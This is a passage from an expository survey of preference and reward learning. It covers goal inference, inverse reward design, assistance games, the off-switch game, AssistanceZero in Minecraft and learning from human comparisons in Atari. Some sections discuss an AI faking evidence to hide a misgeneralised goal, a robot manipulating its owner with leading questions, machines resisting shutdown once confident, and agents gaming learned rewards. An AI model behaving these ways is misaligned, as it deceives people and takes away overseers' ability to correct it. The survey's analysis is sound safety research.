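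This could happen when two options are nearly equal. If c = 4.1 and β = 1, the owner goes round on 52.5% of her walks. If a slight habit of cutting across lowers this to 47.5%, the robot infers that c = 3.9 and ranks the two routes in the wrong order. The distance between the two reward functions is then 1, the largest possible, but the mistake lowers the owner's reward by only 0.1 per trip. Skalse and Abate's distance ignores the overall scale of the rewards, so a large error by their measure may be a small loss in practice.

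### Goal inference with unlimited data and computing power

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, posed an "easy goal inference problem" that sets aside all practical limits. The machine has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it has to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

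Christiano argues that a machine that predicts a person perfectly can copy her perfectly but can't do better than she does. To do better, it needs an error model to identify which parts of her behaviour to discard. He therefore calls the error model "the main affair".

The machine in Christiano's problem already predicts human behaviour perfectly, and many ways of dividing that behaviour into wishes and mistakes give the same predictions. Making predictions more accurate, the usual way to improve a machine learning model, therefore can't show which division is right. Christiano doubts that writing down the division by hand would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. He says that people are not rational agents with some noise added, and that the most principled answer to what the human brain optimises is probably something like reproductive success, which is not what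 anyone is looking for.

Christiano thinks simple error models are good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another. He doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also expects ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour, so he is most interested in what would still be missing even with those predictions.

The argument is convincing about prediction, but it doesn't show that the missing assumptions are hard to find. Christiano himself says an approach built from simple domains might work and might not be very complicated.

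### People who are still learning

A weaker assumption than rationality is that people improve. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study a person who chooses repeatedly and sees her rewards, while a predictor sees only her choices. Their example is a film service whose user is still finding out which films she likes.

The first assumption is that the human's average regret shrinks towards zero over time. The predictor can then find her best option with a simple rule, which is to assume that she values only what she chose last time. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and her total regret never exceeds f(T) after T choices, a robot that follows this rule has a total regret of at most 1 + f(T). For example, if her total regret over 10,000 choices is 100, the robot's is at most 101.

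But the predictor can't learn how much she values the other options. If she always chooses the first option, she has no regret whether the others are worthless or just as good as the first. Her choices are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can guarantee that its average error about the rewards will shrink.

The second model makes stronger assumptions, namely that the person is noisily rational about her current estimates of the rewards and that those estimates become accurate over time. The predictor can then infer from her mistakes how strongly she prefers one option to another. It counts how often she picks each option and takes logarithms, as the robot did with the owner's walks. If her total error grows like √T, the predictor's total error grows only slightly faster, so its average error shrinks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture similar guarantees for other measures of error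 but haven't proved them.

If the robot assumes only that the owner is improving, it can learn the right route in her present garden. To choose a route in a different garden, it needs to know how much she minds the flowers, which requires the stronger assumption about her mistakes. Even the weaker assumption would mislead the robot if the owner settled into a bad habit.

### Confusing means with ends

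An observer can also misjudge what people want when they choose sensibly. If someone picks vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to stay healthy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even slightly confusing what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else can have very bad results.

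The example has three states. An agent earns 0 in the common state, −1 in the means state, which is useful only for reaching the end state, and a large reward M in the end state, which is the one people actually want. Each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε and takes the agent to the means state, where it can stay or move on to the end state. After reaching the end state, it returns to the common state.

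The best policy is to keep moving. Its average reward per step is

ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.97. Suppose the learned reward function is right about the other two states but gives the means a reward of 5 instead of −1. Under the learned function, moving on would earn about 1.03 per step, because the agent would spend most of its time trying to leave the common state. Staying at the means earns 5 per step, so the agent stays there forever. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

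A learned function that simply adds a bonus to the means gives that bonus again at every step. Potential-based shaping also rewards progress, but it subtracts the bonus when the agent leaves a state and, with γ close to 1, gives almost nothing for staying in one.

The confusion can come from a standard method of reward learning, in which people compare short clips of behaviour. The method assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards within it, but they may also judge it by what is likely to happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this, and the clips show single steps from the same starting state, then with unlimited data the method learns the value of each state instead of its reward. In the three-state example, this is enough to produce the worst outcome.

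Marklund and colleagues point to a similar result in an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to use a ladder to reach a key, and an agent trained on a learned reward function stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example, but they expect trouble wherever an end is hard to revisit and the means to it is easy to revisit but unrewarding in itself. A clear case in a deployed system would be stronger evidence than the therapy chatbot they imagine, which keeps prompting small steps because a cured patient would leave.

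### Where a better human model could come from

Designers could have a machine learn people's biases instead of listing them. The forum post *Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers* suggests paying people to pursue simple, known goals while a machine records their mistakes. In the garden, designers could pay the owner to minimise her walking time, then see how often she picks the slower route. The robot would have to assume that she makes the same mistakes when she pursues her own goals. The post also warns that a complete model might need tens of petabytes of very good data.

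Mindermann and Armstrong describe another attempt, which they call a promising first try. It starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit someone who makes systematic mistakes. It avoids their theorem by assuming that the right planner is close to noisily rational, which excludes the reversed planner.

The robot could also ask the owner what she wants. This should help a great deal with the flowerbed, because she can say that she goes round it out of habit. But her answer is also behaviour, which Christiano's table would already include. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a finding that people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions. So the robot still needs a model of when to believe her, though the assumption that people usually tell the truth about simple things is much easier to defend than a full theory of human bias.

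Steinhardt and Evans mention a related proposal to rely on what people choose after careful reflection. If someone has had time to think, consult experts and try the options, her choice is more likely to match her values. A machine would then need to predict only this kind of choice. They add that nobody has yet turned the idea into a practical and safe algorithm.

Some decisions require only weak assumptions about human error. If the robot assumes only that the owner picks the better route more often than the worse one, then 90 detours in 100 walks are strong evidence that she prefers the path. This assumption rules out the reversed owner without specifying β. Choosing a route in a new garden requires a stronger assumption, and advising her on a career would require many more. The theorems show that a machine needs some assumptions, but how many depends on what people ask it to do.

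### People without a single utility function

All of these methods assume that the person has a utility function to find. If she can't rank some options at all, even a perfect model of her mistakes won't produce one.

Peter Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that the problem is worse for decisions that affect who will exist and how well they will live. He draws on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which show that no ranking of populations can satisfy certain widely shared intuitions. One of them leads to a cycle:

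1. Start with a population A of very happy people. Making them slightly happier, and adding many people whose lives are barely worth living, doesn't make things worse.
2. If the added group is large enough, sharing welfare equally at a very low level is at least as good as this unequal result.
3. Raising everyone slightly, to a level that is still very low, is better again.
4. But some very happy populations are at least as good as any population with very low welfare. If A is one of these, it is at least as good as the result of the third step.

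Each step looks reasonable, but together they imply that the last population is both better than A and no better than A. Eckersley argues that learning from people doesn't avoid the contradiction, because their answers to a series of comparisons will contain the same cycle.

Some philosophers respond by rejecting one of the steps, usually the last. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a machine while people disagree about it. He recommends that machines making high-stakes decisions have uncertain objectives. A machine could treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable, but it would have to do so for at least two steps in the cycle. Or it could assign each step a probability of being right. Any complete ranking violates at least one of the four steps, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one is ¼ or more.

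Spizzirri (2026) raises a broader objection in *The Specification Trap*, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin is right, no utility function can represent human values completely. A machine could keep its objectives separate and discard only the options that are worse than another option on every objective. Spizzirri replies that it must still choose among the remaining options, either by weighing the values against each other, choosing arbitrarily or asking a person every time.

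That is true, but people also have to act without an answer. An owner who can't compare flowers with minutes still has to pick a route, and a robot that picks either one for her hasn't acted against her wishes. Berlin's view also allows many comparisons. She may be sure that she would walk 2 extra minutes to spare the flowers and that she wouldn't walk 10, but have no view about anything in between. The robot can represent this as a range for c, from 2 to 10, and still choose a route when the detour is shorter than 2 minutes or longer than 10. It can treat the range much as it would treat ignorance about c, except that watching her for longer may never narrow it.

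## Choosing actions while the utility function is still uncertain

The robot will usually have to start carrying things before it knows the value of c. If it plans as if the most likely value were certain, it may give too little weight to avoiding the flowers. A robot that thinks c is probably 5 but might be 20 has more reason to avoid them than a robot that is sure c is 5.

### Value learners

Daniel Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed agents that keep every candidate utility function in play, and called them value learners. A value learner can pursue any initially unknown utility function, as long as its designers specify what counts as evidence about that function. It chooses its next action by this rule:

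best action = arg max over a of Σ P(h | past, a) · [ Σ P(U | h) · U(h) ]

The outer sum runs over histories h, each a complete record of what the agent might do and observe. P(h | past, a) is the probability of that history, given what has happened so far and the action a. The inner sum runs over the candidate utility functions U. Each term is the history's utility under U, weighted by how probable U would be given the whole history.

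A reinforcement learner uses the same outer sum, but the bracket contains only the total reward it receives in that history. Dewey argued that this goal does not match human goals, and that very capable reinforcement learners would therefore often act in conflict with what people want.

*Superintelligence 21*, a forum post on value learning, illustrates the difference with an owner who says "friendly" when she approves of something. A reinforcement learner tries to get her to say the word as often as possible. A value learner treats the word as evidence of what she wants, and if its other evidence supports an action, it may take that action even when it doesn't expect her to call it friendly. In the garden, a reinforcement learner that earned a point for each thumbs-up would cross whenever the owner couldn't see the bed. A value learner that knew she couldn't see it would gain nothing by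 doing this, because her thumbs-up would give it no information about the tulips.

The robot's choices depend on P(U | h), which the designers have to supply. Suppose they write the rule "c is whatever the owner last said it was". The robot can then ask the owner, "You don't mind losing a few petals, do you?" if it predicts that she will be too polite to object. Her answer sets c to 0, so the robot calculates a loss of 6 for each crossing, compared with 10 for taking the path. If her c is really 9, she loses 15 each time.

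*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when some types of agent have this incentive to steer their own learning, and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem. The incentive also disappears if the designers treat c as a fixed fact and the owner's answer only as evidence about it. A robot that knows she would give the same answer whatever c was would then learn nothing about c from the leading question. But the robot has to know that the question is leading, so a wrong model of the human could bring the problem back.

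### What a question is worth

Suppose the robot has moved to the garden where crossing takes 6 minutes and the path takes 16. From the owner's earlier walks it knows that c is at least 4. It also knows that c is at most 20, and considers every value from 4 to 20 equally likely.

The average value of c is 12, so crossing costs 18 on average and the path costs 16. The path wins by 2 minutes. But crossing would be better if c were below 10, which has a probability of 6/16. In those cases c averages 7, and crossing would save 3 minutes. Learning c before setting out is therefore worth

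6/16 × 3 = 1.125 minutes per trip.

If asking the owner takes less than 1.125 minutes of her time, the robot should ask. If the robot will make 100 trips, the answer is worth 112.5 minutes.

The robot can also ask simpler questions:

| Question | Worth per trip, in minutes |
|---|---|
| What is c? | 1.125 |
| Is c above 10? | 1.125 |
| Is c above 12? | 1 |
| Is c above 16? | 0 |

Asking whether c is above 10 is worth as much as asking for its exact value, because the robot only needs to know which route is better. Asking whether c is above 16 would give the robot information but would be worth nothing, because neither answer would give it a reason to change its plan. If the owner said yes, the robot would take the path, as already planned. If she said no, c would lie between 4 and 16, with an average of 10, and the two routes would tie.

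If the robot can't learn more, its uncertainty doesn't affect what it does. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that an agent in a Markov decision process behaves the same way if we replace its range of possible reward functions with their average. A robot that is unsure about c and can't ask anyone therefore acts just like one that is certain that c = 12.

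Free information never has negative value to an agent that interprets it correctly, because the agent can always ignore it. Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer 30% of the time when the robot asks whether c is above 10. The robot should take the path whatever she says, so the question has no value. A robot that assumed her answer was correct would do 0.15 minutes a trip worse than one that never asked.

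### Smiles and the "query programmer" action

In the comments on Steinhardt's essay *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (2014), Steinhardt and Yudkowsky argued about how a machine should ask such questions. Bayesian methods start with a probability for each hypothesis and update it as evidence comes in. Steinhardt defended methods that guarantee a certain level of performance without assuming anything about where the data come from.

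His main example was online learning, the theory behind the regret bounds for a learner that sees its losses. Someone who sees other people's bets before betting on each horse race can do almost as well as the best of those people after fairly few races, even if there are a billion people to follow. If the most anyone can lose on a race is 1, the textbook upper bound on total regret over 10,000 races is 322 with a billion other people and 59 with two.

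Yudkowsky doubted that such guarantees would help with an AI whose circumstances change. He returned to the smiles example from their conversation the year before, in which an AI makes people happy only until it has another way to produce smiles. In the new version, once the AI is smart enough, it realises that it ought to preserve its programmers' bad generalisation, and it fakes its evidence until it has the nanotechnology to fill the universe with smiley faces. Yudkowsky called this the Context Change Problem, which he had originally used to argue against trusting an AI on the basis of its past behaviour.

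The faked evidence makes the problem harder. Even honest records of the AI's past behaviour would show no regret, because smiles and happiness had always occurred together. An AI that fakes its evidence can also keep the programmers from finding out later.

Yudkowsky's own idea, which he described as very rough, was a Bayesian AI that would learn a utility function and "explicitly query model ambiguity back to the programmers". It might decide when to ask by calculating the value of information.

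Suppose the AI considers two hypotheses: people want smiles, or people want happiness. Carrying on as before is worth 1 under either hypothesis. Covering a city in smiley faces is worth 100 if people want smiles and −1,000 if they want happiness. If the hypotheses are equally likely, the AI should carry on as before, and a reliable answer from the programmers about what people want is worth 49.5. If the AI is 99.9% sure that people want smiles, it will cover the city unless it can ask, but an answer is still worth about 1. If happiness isn't among its hypotheses at all, an answer is worth nothing to the AI, and it covers the city without asking.

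Steinhardt thought the smiles example was a bad test, because judging whether a technique would pass it took a lot of hand-waving. He also thought that any agent able to function at close to human level would cope with changes of context. Another commenter replied that such changes trip humans up very often, and asked where this robustness would come from.

Steinhardt still answered the question by proposing that the AI do online learning with an extra action, "query programmer", which always has a small negative utility, say −0.001. The penalty is small enough that the AI would ask whenever it had non-trivial uncertainty, but it would eventually encourage the AI to act on its own. He acknowledged that the algorithm would need a way to put an upper bound on the regret of the other actions, and said his proposal needed about as much fleshing out as Yudkowsky's.

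The argument makes the two proposals look more different than they are. If Yudkowsky's AI can ask a question at a loss of 0.001 utility, it will ask about the smiley faces unless it thinks the chance that people want happiness is below about one in a million. The proposals differ in where the estimate of possible harm comes from, and neither specifies it.

Yudkowsky leaves open which utility functions the AI considers, what initial probability it assigns to each, and how an answer should change those probabilities. His AI asks about an ambiguity only if both readings are among the utility functions it considers. He also doesn't explain how to ensure that the AI asks honestly instead of steering the programmers towards the answer that suits it.

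Steinhardt's proposal doesn't depend on a list of utility functions with probabilities, but it leaves open how to set the upper bound on regret. A bound based on the record would be close to zero just before the smiley faces, so the AI would not ask. The AI would never stop asking if the bound allowed for every conceivable disaster, because the bound would then never fall. The usual guarantees for online learning don't solve this problem because they limit total regret, and a single catastrophic round adds at most 1 to a total that the guarantees allow to reach 59.

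Steinhardt recognised this difficulty. For any program that could be generating the AI's utilities, there is another, not much longer, that behaves identically until the present decision and then assigns it an enormous penalty. He said that a Bayesian approach gives this possibility a low initial probability but doesn't rule it out. Without any assumptions, moving a speck of dust might make the universe explode. He considered the choice of assumptions an important unsolved problem, and both proposals depend on how it is solved.

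### Inverse reward design

Programmers often give a machine some information about what they want before it asks anything, because they write it a reward function. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written function as evidence about the true one. They assume that designers tend to write reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind:

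P(written function | true function) ∝ exp(β × true return in the training environment)

The return here is what a robot optimising the written function would achieve by the designer's true standard. As before, β measures how reliable the person is.

Suppose the designer of the garden robot must write either c = 0 or c = 20, and β = 1. She tests the robot in the garden where the path takes 10 minutes, so it crosses the bed if c = 0 and takes the path if c = 20. She will write 0 only 0.7% of the time if her true c is 9, because the crossings would bother her, but about 95% of the time if her true c is 1. A robot programmed with c = 0 can therefore infer that she probably doesn't mind about the flowers.

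Now suppose she tests the robot in a paved yard. Both functions lead to the same behaviour there, so she is equally likely to write either, whatever she thinks of flowers. The robot therefore can't learn anything about c from the 0. When it first meets a flowerbed, it should act on what it believed about flowers before it read its program.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't imagine that it might encounter lava, so her reward function doesn't penalise it. A robot that simply maximises this function drives through the lava. A robot that uses inverse reward design infers that Alice would have written the same function whether or not she minded about lava, since there was none where she tested it. Because it plans cautiously, it avoids states whose reward is very uncertain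 and drives around the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid. In some versions, the robot had no label for lava and had to work from raw sensor readings. In another test, two sensors' readings had always matched during training but then differed on some squares. The written reward function happened to rely on one of these sensors, so a robot that took it literally went to squares that only that sensor identified as the target, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified. They report that their method did substantially better than taking the reward function literally.

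The exact method takes a great deal of computation, because the robot has to work out how it would have behaved under every function the designer might have written. One approximation is to find the best behaviour in the training environment under the written function, treat it as β expert demonstrations, and run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. A larger β represents more trust in the designer.

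The method requires the robot to know where the designer tested it and, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, which reward functions she was choosing from. It can also waste effort, because a fireproof robot will still take the long way around lava until someone tells it that Alice doesn't mind it driving through.

### Assistance games

Alice writes her reward function and leaves the robot to interpret it. In an assistance game, the person stays and acts alongside the robot. They share the same reward function, but the robot doesn't know its parameters, θ. *AssistanceZero* credits two groups with introducing these games, one in 2014 as "hidden-goal MDPs" and the other in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning".

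Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person behaves as she would if nobody were learning from her. In an assistance game, she has a reason to teach, because the robot will use what it learns to help her.

Suppose the owner takes one walk in the old garden, where the path takes 10 minutes, while the robot watches. The robot will then make 5 trips in the new garden, where the path takes 16. As far as the robot can tell, c could still be anywhere between 4 and 20. If the owner just takes the better route, which is the path, the robot learns nothing new and takes the path on all 5 trips.

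But she could cross the bed as a signal. This costs her an extra c − 4 on her own walk. If the robot then crosses too, it saves her 10 − c on each trip. The signal is worth sending if

c − 4 < 5(10 − c), which means c < 9.

With c = 5, she gives up 1 minute and gets back 25. A robot that expects her to reason like this concludes from the crossing that c is below 9, but one that thinks she is only choosing her own best route wrongly concludes that c is below 4.

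To find the robot's best policy, designers can fix a model of how the owner behaves for each θ. The game then becomes a partially observable Markov decision process in which θ is part of the hidden state. The best policy accounts for how much an action helps now and how much it will reveal about θ. The robot has no incentive to deceive the owner, because its reward depends on θ rather than on whether she seems pleased. As with Dewey's value learner, this holds only to the extent that the model of her behaviour is accurate.

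### The off-switch game

An owner who doesn't like what the robot is doing can turn it off. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. But a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent this, since it can't achieve that objective once it is off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this in a small assistance game. The robot has a plan and can carry it out without giving the human a chance to intervene, propose it and wait, or switch itself off. If the robot waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. Being off is worth 0. Only the human knows what the plan is worth to her.

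Suppose the robot thinks that the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once yields

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

on average. If the robot defers to a human who never makes mistakes, she allows the good plan and stops the bad one, so deferring yields 0.6 × 10 = 6. Her decision gives the robot information that is worth 4.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. Even without a built-in tendency to obey, a robot that wants what is best for the human has a reason to leave the off switch alone, because she will use it only when the plan is bad.

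Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e. Deferring yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

which is more than 2 only while e is below 0.4. If she decided by tossing a coin, deferring would yield 1, and the robot would do better to go ahead. From the robot's point of view, her hand on the switch would then be no more informative than a lightning strike.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the robot's ignorance in the standard form for games of incomplete information. Nature first draws the plan's value at random, and only the human sees it.

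### When the machine has finished learning

The robot's incentive to defer comes from its uncertainty, so it should weaken as the robot learns. Let p be the probability that the robot assigns to the plan being good. Acting yields 20p − 10 and deferring yields 10p − 10e, so deferring is better than acting only if

e < 1 − p

In other words, the robot defers only if it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong about the plan than it is. For a human who errs 10% of the time, the figures are:

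| Robot's p | Acting | Deferring | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5 | Defer |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7 | Defer |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8 | Tie |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 8.9 | Act |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in the limiting case, where the robot is certain of the plan's value, deferring to the human is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

This is the basis of an objection that Yudkowsky has called the problem of fully updated deference. The problem arises once the robot expects to learn nothing more from the human's decisions, even if it is still uncertain about the utility function. It will then act on the average of the remaining candidate utility functions and treat an attempt to switch it off as a mistake to prevent.

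One reply is that the robot should behave this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an automated car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows that it should drive there safely, and the toddler doesn't know when to stop it, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. If the robot's probabilities are right, it stops deferring only when deferring would make the human worse off.

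But the proof assumes that the robot's beliefs match the actual distribution of the plan's value. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that its plan is good, when plans like it are good only 60% of the time, and the human errs 5% of the time. The robot calculates an expected value of 9.8 for acting and 9.4 for deferring, so it acts. The true expected values are 2 for acting and 5.5 for deferring. An off switch is most useful when the designers have made a mistake, but the same mistake, such as building a robot that treats its owner's habits as her preferences, can make the robot confident that it doesn't need one.

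Another reply is that people know things that the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that knew the human's utility function exactly could choose a disastrous action if it lacked a fact that she knew. The garden robot may have learned c perfectly and still benefit from stopping when the owner waves at it, because she can see a wasps' nest by the path. Each new kind of plan also raises new questions about what she wants. These gaps in the robot's knowledge could keep it deferring for a long time in a changing world, but they give no protection if the robot wrongly thinks it has all the relevant facts.

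Designers could also try to make a machine accept shutdown without relying on its uncertainty about the utility function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe earlier attempts by Nate Soares and others to add an off switch to a given utility function without otherwise changing the machine's behaviour. At best, the machine ended up indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

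The objection shows that uncertainty about the utility function isn't enough to guarantee a working off switch. It is a weaker argument against building uncertain machines, because a robot that is still learning has a reason to let people stop it, while a robot with a fixed objective generally doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues claim only that an "appropriate level" of uncertainty leads to safer designs, and they don't provide a way to maintain that level.

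### An assistance game in Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny worlds, because the robot has to plan for every θ it considers possible. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues tackled a much larger game, set in a version of Minecraft. A person and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, but only the person sees the blueprint. Both receive +1 for each block either of them correctly places or breaks, and −1 for each mistake.

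Laidlaw and colleagues began with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and trained the assistant alongside a simulated human. The assistant learned to build almost nothing. It didn't know the blueprint, so most of its early attempts were wrong and lost points, and the shared reward also varied with the human's actions. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped slightly, but they warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then stop the human from acting in order to take those actions itself.

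Their own algorithm separates working out what the person wants from deciding what to do about it. It extends AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by searching through possible moves with the help of a neural network. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules and the score. The assistant knows neither the blueprint nor what the human will do next, so its network also learns to predict both:

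1. From everything that has happened so far, the network estimates the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house. It also predicts the human's next action.
2. A tree search uses these predictions to simulate the results of different actions and estimate their rewards.
3. The assistant acts on the result of the search.
4. After each batch of games, training moves the network's predictions towards the real blueprints and the human's actual actions, and its choice of moves towards those that the search preferred.

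Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on houses that they hadn't seen in training, with a simulated human as the partner:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant did just as well when it used the trained network alone, without search, so its advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation during the test.

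The choice of simulated human also mattered. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and compared eight models with the recordings. Models trained to maximise reward predicted people's actions badly and built far too fast. One finished 79% of the house within three minutes, compared with 25% for people. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted individual actions well but built too slowly. The best of them finished 71% after 20 minutes, compared with 95% for people. The most useful model, which combined imitation with planning, finished 26% after three minutes and 91% after 20, and they used it to train their final assistant.

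They then compared this assistant with two others that learned by imitation. One acted only when it was confident about what the human would do next, much like software that autocompletes code. The other had further training on recordings of an expert human assistant. The improved simulated human needed 245 building actions when working alone, about 240 with either imitation-trained assistant, and 179 with the assistant from the assistance game.

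The new assistant also helped real people. Participants built the same house five times. After a practice build, they worked alone, with the better-trained imitator, with the new assistant and with an expert human, in random order. On average, they rated the new assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's 1.7 and the expert's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often broke the other misplaced ones.

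This is good evidence that a machine can plan usefully with an enormous number of possible goals. However, the goals are all houses, and each participant had a complete blueprint. The assistant did not know the utility function during each game, but training was a case of known utility because the designers had every blueprint and could compute the exact score of each action. Training a garden robot this way would require many owners' wishes to be written down beforehand, and a realistic model of how each owner behaves.

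Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare their assistant with one trained on human ratings, the usual method for chatbots, because it was unclear how anyone would rate single moves such as a step to the left. They suggest how to build an assistance game for chatbots. Designers would collect descriptions of tasks that people might want done and have one language model play a user who wants one of them done. The assistant would see only the conversation, so it would have a reason to ask clarifying questions. Another language model would read the task description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For coding tasks, a hidden set of tests could replace this judge, but for most other requests the assistant would train against a learned score, which risks overoptimisation.

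## Learned rewards compared with known rewards in experiments

To measure how much not knowing the utility function hurts a learner's performance, researchers can pick a task that has a score, such as a video game, and hide the score from the learner. The learner trains on someone's judgements of its behaviour instead. The researchers then compare its score with that of a learner that trained on the score directly.

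### Learning from comparisons

The garden robot could film two of its trips and ask the owner which she preferred. Most hidden-score experiments work this way, because people compare two clips more consistently than they mark each one out of ten. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran three processes side by side:

1. The policy acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
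2. A program picks pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A person picks the better clip, calls a tie or says that she can't tell.
3. A neural network, the reward model, adjusts its predictions to fit the answers so far.

The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, links rewards to answers. If R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards added up over each clip, then

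P(the person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The probability of choosing one clip over the other depends only on the difference between their totals. It is 50% if the totals are equal, 73% if the clip leads by 1, and 95% if it leads by 3. This is the same noisy rationality, applied to a choice between two clips.

The reward model is trained much like an image classifier, with the person's answer as the label. If the predicted reward for clip 1 is 1 higher than for clip 2, the loss is 0.31 when the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 when they pick clip 2. If it is 10 higher and they pick clip 2 by mistake, the loss is 10, so a few mistakes could distort the whole reward function. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which limits the loss from any one answer to about 3.

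### Simulated robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues first tried eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop to the right. For most of them, the raters were contractors who had read a sentence or two about the goal and took three to five seconds per answer. The team also used a synthetic rater, a program that always picks the clip with the higher hidden score.

With 700 comparisons, the learned rewards did nearly as well as the true ones on all eight tasks, though training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, they did slightly better than the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model assigned reward to any behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, which made learning easier. This confusion of means with ends, which may have helped here, trapped the agent in Marklund and colleagues' example.

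The seven Atari games were harder. The human raters gave 5,500 answers per game, and the results varied:

- In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic comparisons were enough to match or come close to training on the score.
- In Seaquest and Q\*bert, synthetic comparisons got there eventually, but more slowly. With human raters, the Q\*bert agent never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.
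- In Space Invaders and Breakout, the learned reward never caught up.
- In Enduro, a driving game, human raters did better than the score. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely scores, but the raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

Each result with human raters comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, followed this up with nine games. Their agents began by imitating an expert player, then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons, mostly from a synthetic rater. The comparison with the same algorithm trained on the true score is the clearest early measure of what hiding the score costs:

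| Game | Learned reward | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

The learned reward did worse than the known reward in seven of the nine games. In four of those it still reached between 60% and 80% of the known reward's score, but in Seaquest it reached only 4%. The Seaquest agent never learned to bring its submarine up for air, partly because the experiment had removed the signal that a game was over. The comparisons also didn't show how many more points the game gives for bringing divers to the surface than for shooting enemies, because a synthetic rater gives the same answer whether two clips earned 10 and 11 points or 10 and 100.

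Ibarz and colleagues warn that the comparison is uneven, because raters judged less than 1% of what one agent did, while the other agent saw its score at every step. An agent that saw its score only 1% of the time would have done very badly. The table therefore shows the effect of replacing constant scoring with about nine hours of a rater's time, and not knowing the utility function accounts for only part of that effect.

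The choice of learning algorithm can matter as much as the reward. With comparisons alone, Christiano and colleagues' algorithm scored 0 in Enduro and 10,000 in BeamRider, while Ibarz and colleagues' scored 1,600 and 3,000.

When human raters replaced the synthetic one, scores were similar in most games but clearly lower in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The raters made mistakes on 5% to 10% of the pairs, which seriously hurt performance only in Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout they also cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent sometimes earned the most reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they punished deaths, which the game doesn't, and the agent became passive.

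These raters were supposed to be teaching the game, so it is more likely that they mistook careful play for the goal, when it was only a means to a high score. If a rater did prefer careful play to a high score, though, the low score wouldn't be a loss to her.

### Hidden-score experiments in 2025 and 2026

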